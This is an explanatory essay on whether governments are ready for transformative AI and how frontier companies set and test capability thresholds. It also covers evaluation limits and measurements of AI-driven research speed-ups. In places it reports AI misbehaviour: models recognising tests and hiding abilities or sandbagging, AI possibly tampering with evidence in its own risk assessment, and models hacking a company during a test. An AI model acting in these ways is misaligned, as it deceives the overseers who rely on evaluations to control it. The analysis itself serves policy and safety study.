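# Government preparedness for transformative AI and the obligations of frontier companies

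## The claim that governments are unprepared

Government preparedness for transformative AI means the ability of states to find out what advanced AI can do, decide how to respond, and carry out the decision. The question arises because a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models, which learn from vast amounts of data and can write, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, work through long tasks alone. Since 2023 governments have held summits about these models and passed some laws, but many researchers, officials and company leaders still think the institutions best placed to lead are largely unready. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concluded that "we are not sufficiently prepared" for the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and make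 years of progress in months. Some of the researchers behind this warning work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the technology in question.

### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy, security or society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, and usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. A system could be one without being the other. A model that was superb at finding software flaws but mediocre at everything else could disrupt national security without anyone calling it AGI, and a fully general system might change little if it were very expensive to run.

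Terms for advanced AI are used loosely. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs work on global AI risks at the Canadian think tank CIGI, said in February 2026 that the world is least ready for AGI and superintelligence. He then described both as systems that "vastly surpass humans across all cognitive capabilities", according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), though most writers would reserve that description for superintelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses the term "Powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it is likely to arrive if capabilities keep rising with computing power for another year or two.

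A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time, and a frontier company is a company that trains such models. Because this definition is relative, the models and companies it covers keep changing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, instead defined a frontier model as one that might be capable enough to cause severe harm, though some of its authors preferred to define the frontier by novel and broad capabilities. The danger-based definition ties a law to its purpose, but someone must judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the law covers it. Ranking models by capability avoids that problem, but last year's leading model then drops out of the class even though it is as capable as before.

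Much of the disagreement over definitions arises because people use them for different purposes. An economist can wait to see whether AI proves as consequential as the industrial revolution, but if legislators made that the trigger for a law, they would not know the law applied until afterwards.

### Four complaints under one word

The fullest journalistic account, by Satariano and Kang, appeared in the New York Times in September 2026. The Straits Times ran it as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, and The Indian Express reprinted it at greater length. More than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts pointed to one of the widest gaps ever between policymaking and a technology. But "unprepared" covers at least four complaints, each of which a government could address without addressing the others: governments do not know what companies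 are building, cannot decide in time, lack the powers or staff to act, or cannot coordinate with each other.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters that governments know too little about AI and that none is "nearly as deep on this as they have to be" (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). This is his impression, though he has discussed AI with several world leaders. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) offers firmer support. The panel, a group of 40 scientists and experts set up by the UN General Assembly, found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves. Chan and colleagues add that companies use new models internally first, so they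 could automate much of their own research before anyone outside noticed.

Amodei argues that governments act too slowly to keep up with AI. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he says, AI can go from an amusing toy to his country of geniuses. He grants that legislatures often have good reason to be slow, because governments hold grave powers, but he worries that even the latest measures are at least a year behind the technology. Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on technology policy in Keir Starmer's government, told the Times, "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months." Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams'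 *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The European Union's AI Act fits this complaint well. The Commission proposed it in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators reworked it to cover general-purpose models and adopted it in 2024, and by 2026 companies were selling agents that act with little human oversight. The American case fits less well, because legislators drafted a bill quickly but it lacked majority support. Representative Lori Trahan read in April 2026 that Anthropic considered its new Mythos model too dangerous for the public. She found a Republican colleague on the House floor that same day, and they quickly drafted a testing bill. Five months later it had not come to a vote. Satariano and Kang report that some members wanted to wait for the midterm elections, some did not want to cross President Trump, and companies lobbied heavily.

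*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a legal study, divides the capacity to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. The European Union has plenty of legal authority over AI but is short of staff. Its regulators can demand information, order fixes and ultimately block a model across the Union. Satariano and Kang found that the AI safety unit in the Commission office that is to carry out many of the rules has only about 40 people. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the AI Act who resigned from the Commission in 2024, said the goal had been "to pass the law and think about implementation later". According to the United Nations panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in AI and adapt their rules to it.

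The complaint about coordination is mainly about the United States and China, and many countries are waiting to see what those two do. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 without agreeing on safety protocols, and the same week Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would reject "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but these measures fall well short of common rules. A few days after the meeting, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the two countries were heading for confrontation. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, according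 to UN trade and development figures that the United Nations panel cites.

Coordination also has costs. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can require long negotiations. A country that keeps its own rules has therefore not necessarily failed.

The same caution applies to the absence of law. India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Kenya have taken a lighter approach or chosen to wait. Trump holds that regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China. These policies may be mistaken, but a government that has considered the matter and declined to regulate differs from one that never understood it. A fairer test of preparedness is whether a government could change course quickly if the evidence changed. That requires information, staff and reserve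 legal powers, which a government with a light-touch policy needs as much as any other, perhaps more.

### Why the knowledge comes late

Two more general difficulties underlie the complaints. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the first, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this observation to AI. By the time the need is plain, businesses, customers and infrastructure have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars call the second, related difficulty the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological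 change.

Part of the delay in regulating AI was deliberate, and some of the people most worried about AI recommended it. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons, but it could not say what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Amodei argues that a detailed law written then could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risk. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants binding tests and wants the government to have the power to block releases.

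Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. As an example of a rule that became outdated, they cite the stricter duties that some governance approaches apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of calculation. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them calculate longer while answering, which a threshold based on training does not capture. The UN panel's report describes the same dilemma, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at its launch in July 2026 (UN News, 2026).

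Collingridge was less fatalistic than the people who quote him. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments, and he did not think it insurmountable. He favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in. For AI, that points towards rules a regulator can easily revise and plans that officials write now and carry out when agreed warning signs appear, rather than towards simply waiting.

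The other difficulty is that companies know more about their models than governments do. Developers already know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or intellectual property. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct it, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues add that companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones the public can use.

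A disclosure law could close this gap, but time alone will not. Several jurisdictions have begun to require transparency and incident reports, but it is too early to know how useful the results will be. Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

### From pledges to laws and incidents

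The public history of the subject is short.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies give the White House voluntary safety pledges |
| November 2023 | First AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
| 2024 | European Union adopts the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Paris summit; the US and UK decline to sign its declaration |
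| July 2025 | European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report; India AI Impact Summit |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | US executive order on advanced AI |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report; first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva; OpenAI models hack the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
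| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |

Company promises come first in this list, and most laws follow two or more years later. People ask frontier companies to take on duties in the meantime because the companies hold information that governments lack, can test or hold back a model without waiting for a vote, and profit from a product whose harms may fall on people who never bought it. But a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The companies may not be ready either. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, extends the charge of unpreparedness to OpenAI. A general promise to be careful is of little use, because nobody can say when a company has broken it. More useful promises name a capability threshold, a level of ability (such as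 materially helping someone to make a biological weapon) at which the company must add stronger safeguards or stop.

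## How a capability threshold is set and tested

A company sets a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm. It begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them today. For example, if people who might want to start an epidemic are held back mainly by lack of skill, the capability to watch for is the ability to supply that skill.

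The wording of a threshold depends heavily on which potential attackers the company has in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is its safety framework, a published document that sets out its thresholds, tests and promised measures. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses it by significantly helping them to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The second concerns a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates that wants to invent a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Such a team needs one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so this threshold depends on whether the model could take that specialist's place.

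Some dangers get no threshold because nobody knows how to test for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, measurable threats. OpenAI keeps a separate list of areas where it is still working out threat models and tests, including nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

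The next step is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers cannot let a novice build a real weapon, so they measure something related. For example, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses two sets of biology questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A high score shows that the model can answer many relevant biology questions, but not that a beginner could follow its advice, obtain the materials and successfully complete weeks of laboratory work.

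Models keep improving between tests, so tests should give a warning some way before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods). A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the number and asked its staff for informal estimates instead. The Shanghai framework uses "yellow lines", which bring extra oversight before a model reaches a "red line". Under the European Union's code of practice, companies should define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and set trigger points for further tests before that level.

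At the leading companies, insiders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies mainly on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are needed. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

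The capability threshold and the promised measure together form an "if-then commitment", in which the company promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises software filters that block dangerous requests, stricter control over who can bypass them, rewards for people who find ways past them, and protection against theft of the model.

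### The current thresholds compared

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. Each has a general definition that applies to all risk categories and a more detailed one for each category. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the wording for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, also "tracked" levels, which are reached earlier.

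| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | No threshold | Critical level for misuse |
| Biological weapons | High: "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Critical: "could introduce unprecedented new pathways" | Significantly helps people with basic training to make a weapon, or replaces the scarce experts needed to invent one | Critical level for misuse |
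| Automated AI research | The same general definitions as for biology | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Critical levels for machine-learning research |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | The company's own plan, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Assessment and safeguards from the tracked level; approved safety case before broad release |

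The biggest difference is in cybersecurity, where a model could reach OpenAI's highest level without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reserves its policy for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and cyberattacks alone arguably would not go that far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands this argument but finds the omission odd. The policy says Anthropic can still hold back a model for reasons its thresholds do not cover, but outsiders then have no published threshold to hold the company to.

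Recent revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have changed what the company must do when a model reaches a threshold more than they have changed the thresholds themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said that Anthropic could not promise to do the latter alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay if it clearly has the lead with a model past its automated-research threshold, or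 if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic does not.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems about right for the table of thresholds, though the rewrite added some duties. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly.

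OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released a similar model. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and had not yet worked out what it would do about critical capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

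Google DeepMind has moved towards stricter rules. It extended its approach for advanced AI research capabilities to large-scale use of models inside the company (Google DeepMind, 2025). The tracked levels in its April 2026 update call for assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, explains that the update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding defences against insiders and well-funded criminals or other non-state groups.

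### Counting calculations instead

A company can't test a model before it exists, so lawmakers who want to know earlier which models deserve attention often use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total before training begins because it has to decide how many chips to use and for how long.

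The usual approximation is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of calculations per parameter for each token. The model needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

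For a model with one trillion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both 10^25 and 10^26, the two figures that appear in European and American laws. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the lower figure. But companies usually train a model further after this main run to make it better at reasoning or using tools. Another 10^24 FLOP, about 11% more, would bring the smaller model up to 10^25. Whether a law applies to that model may therefore depend on whether the law counts later training and how honestly the developer calculates the total.

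A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Anthropic's policy illustrates a normal year of progress with a threefold increase in the compute developers use and a threefold gain in the efficiency of their methods. If efficiency did improve that fast, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 4 × 10^25 after one year and about 4.4 × 10^24 after three, which is below both thresholds. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that training compute also leaves out the computation models do while answering.

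Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. Europe's code of practice partly uses it this way. Zhang and colleagues note that training compute is one of the measures that can trigger a lighter round of testing.

### Where the tests break down

Many tests have become too easy. Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software that exploits security flaws, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. A much better model would get the same score, so the result shows only the minimum level of Astra's ability. Anthropic has had the same problem with tests of automated AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary on the company's report, noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between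 models. Six months earlier, Anthropic had said that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic now judges whether a threshold has been crossed partly by the overall pace of progress. Under its policy, "dramatic acceleration" crosses the threshold, meaning that AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. In its illustration, compute and efficiency together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort need not produce twice the progress.

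This measure does not saturate, but estimating a trend takes several models, and by then the change may be well under way. Anthropic must also judge how much of a speed-up came from AI and how much from extra chips or staff. It revised the definition in both April and July 2026, and said in the later version that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, for example because the task looks artificial. They might behave better than usual or hide what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than the company believes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its concerns included the possibility that awareness of being tested had weakened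 the results, according to a summary by PulseAugur. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially about what a model would choose to do rather than what it can do, although none of this shows that models routinely conceal dangerous abilities.

As AI takes over more research, the problem could extend from the tests to the interpretation of their results. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being good at deception. The company would then have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence about itself.

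A simpler fault is that testers may not try hard enough to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. This can make a large difference to the result. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But an attacker with months to spare can try all of these techniques and more, so a poor test result doesn't establish the limit of what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of at least a dozen companies and found that only seven dealt with elicitation.

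Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said that its biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, as TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reported. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security without waiting for a final answer, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level.

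When tests are too weak to show whether a model is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether a safeguard applies. If the safeguard applies only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, the developer can carry on without it. Applying the safeguard until someone has shown that the model is not dangerous is more cautious, but may impose costly safeguards on models that never needed them. A framework that does not say which rule it uses leaves the most important decision for later.

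### Promises without dates

A large advantage of if-then commitments over ordinary planning is that nobody needs to know when a capability will arrive. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) contrasts them with the way governments usually prepare, which is to rank risks by likelihood and impact. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but plans built around it did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive, so a plan that depends on the date is likely to be wrong. People who expect it in two years can still agree with those who expect it in twenty on what to do if it appears.

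Some forecasting is still necessary, because safeguards take time to build. Europe's code of practice asks companies to estimate when they might pass their highest risk level, so that authorities can prepare. Mengesha and colleagues likewise think governments need to decide who will act, and with what powers and staff, well before a model crosses a threshold.

The main objection is that people who agree on the promise may still disagree about whether its condition has been met. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disputes over thresholds have blocked joint action. They add that AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would help people agree about how risky models were, but Mowshowitz notes that this did not happen, especially in biology.

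The threshold for automated research shows that such a dispute can arise even when outsiders have unusually good access. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, much of which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said the threshold appeared to have been crossed, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI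 in 2027*.

Days later, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told American financial regulators that the company itself had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a promise that begins "if a model reaches this capability" does not specify what to do when the company has met the threshold but the model has not.

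## How fast the thresholds are approaching

One reason METR and Anthropic could disagree about the automated-research threshold is that it is partly defined by the speed of progress, which is hard to measure. Most other thresholds are levels of ability, and the speed of progress determines how long companies and governments have to prepare for them. Measurements show very fast progress on tasks that a computer can mark, but much less impressive results on work that needs judgement. Forecasts differ largely because forecasters trust different measurements.

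### Benchmarks and task lengths

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score then rose by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 among models without this ability.

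In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, and a rise of 14 points a year would have brought that to about 168 by November, so Anthropic's new model was about five months ahead of the trend. A single score could be a fluke, and the June score alone had a margin of error of about three points either way. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 soon afterwards, which makes that less likely.

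It is hard to picture what an extra ten points means in practice. METR's "time horizon" is easier to grasp. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a skilled person would need for each. It then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, but reaches 80% only on tasks of two hours or less. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore far from doing a day's work reliably.

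METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizon in METR's original data doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A more recent account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months, presumably because growth has been faster in the last few years than over the whole period. In early 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and past growth implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, wrote that her month-old forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative".

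The measure becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, because paying experts to spend days on a test task is slow and expensive. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have come from this easier stretch. However, the best models passed it some time ago, and beyond it difficulty rises with length roughly as METR had assumed.

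METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, though the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement.

### Progress inside the companies

All these figures are for public models. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence about the better models that companies keep internal. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, which included scores for three models better than any then available to the public, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of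 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The evidence that progress is speeding up depends largely on the internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The think tank IFP noted that Epoch's independent data showed no recent speed-up as of August.

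METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers have to take this attribution largely on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

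In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was working under human supervision, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic told METR that most of the speed-up still came from AI assisting people rather than from AI working alone.

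Figures for individual productivity are weaker evidence. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions poorly. The amount of code produced is no better as a measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain.

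Writing code is also only part of research. According to IFP, models of research automation usually add a second ability, "research taste", or judging which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran them, so differences in programming ability could not explain the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

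This is the strongest published evidence that AI is gaining research judgement. IFP cites a smaller example, in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time. Both tests gave the model a problem with results that could be scored. Neither covered the different skill of deciding which problem a laboratory should work on for the next year.

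OpenAI's internal figures cover tasks closer to ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company concluded that humans were still central to AI development, but its researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

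### Results on real work

Epoch tested whether the models at the top of its index could do Epoch's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models real Epoch tasks and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

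The scores are not low, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But Epoch would have needed an employee to redo or repair everything they produced. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 26%, because the raters for that figure were also models.

METR found something similar in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to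 show.

Outside the laboratories, AI has increased coding more than it has increased the supply of new software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep pace with coding either. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly creates a backlog.

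In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures support him on the level of ability. An agent that succeeds on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of perhaps three hours, whereas METR had measured five hours on its own tasks for a model released almost a year earlier.

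These results support Naam less on growth. By October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, task length more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam could still be right about growth at an 80% success rate, which matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. He also used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

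### How AI research could speed itself up

The forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner, and that one speeds up research further. Some proposals would interrupt the loop by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help improve later ones.

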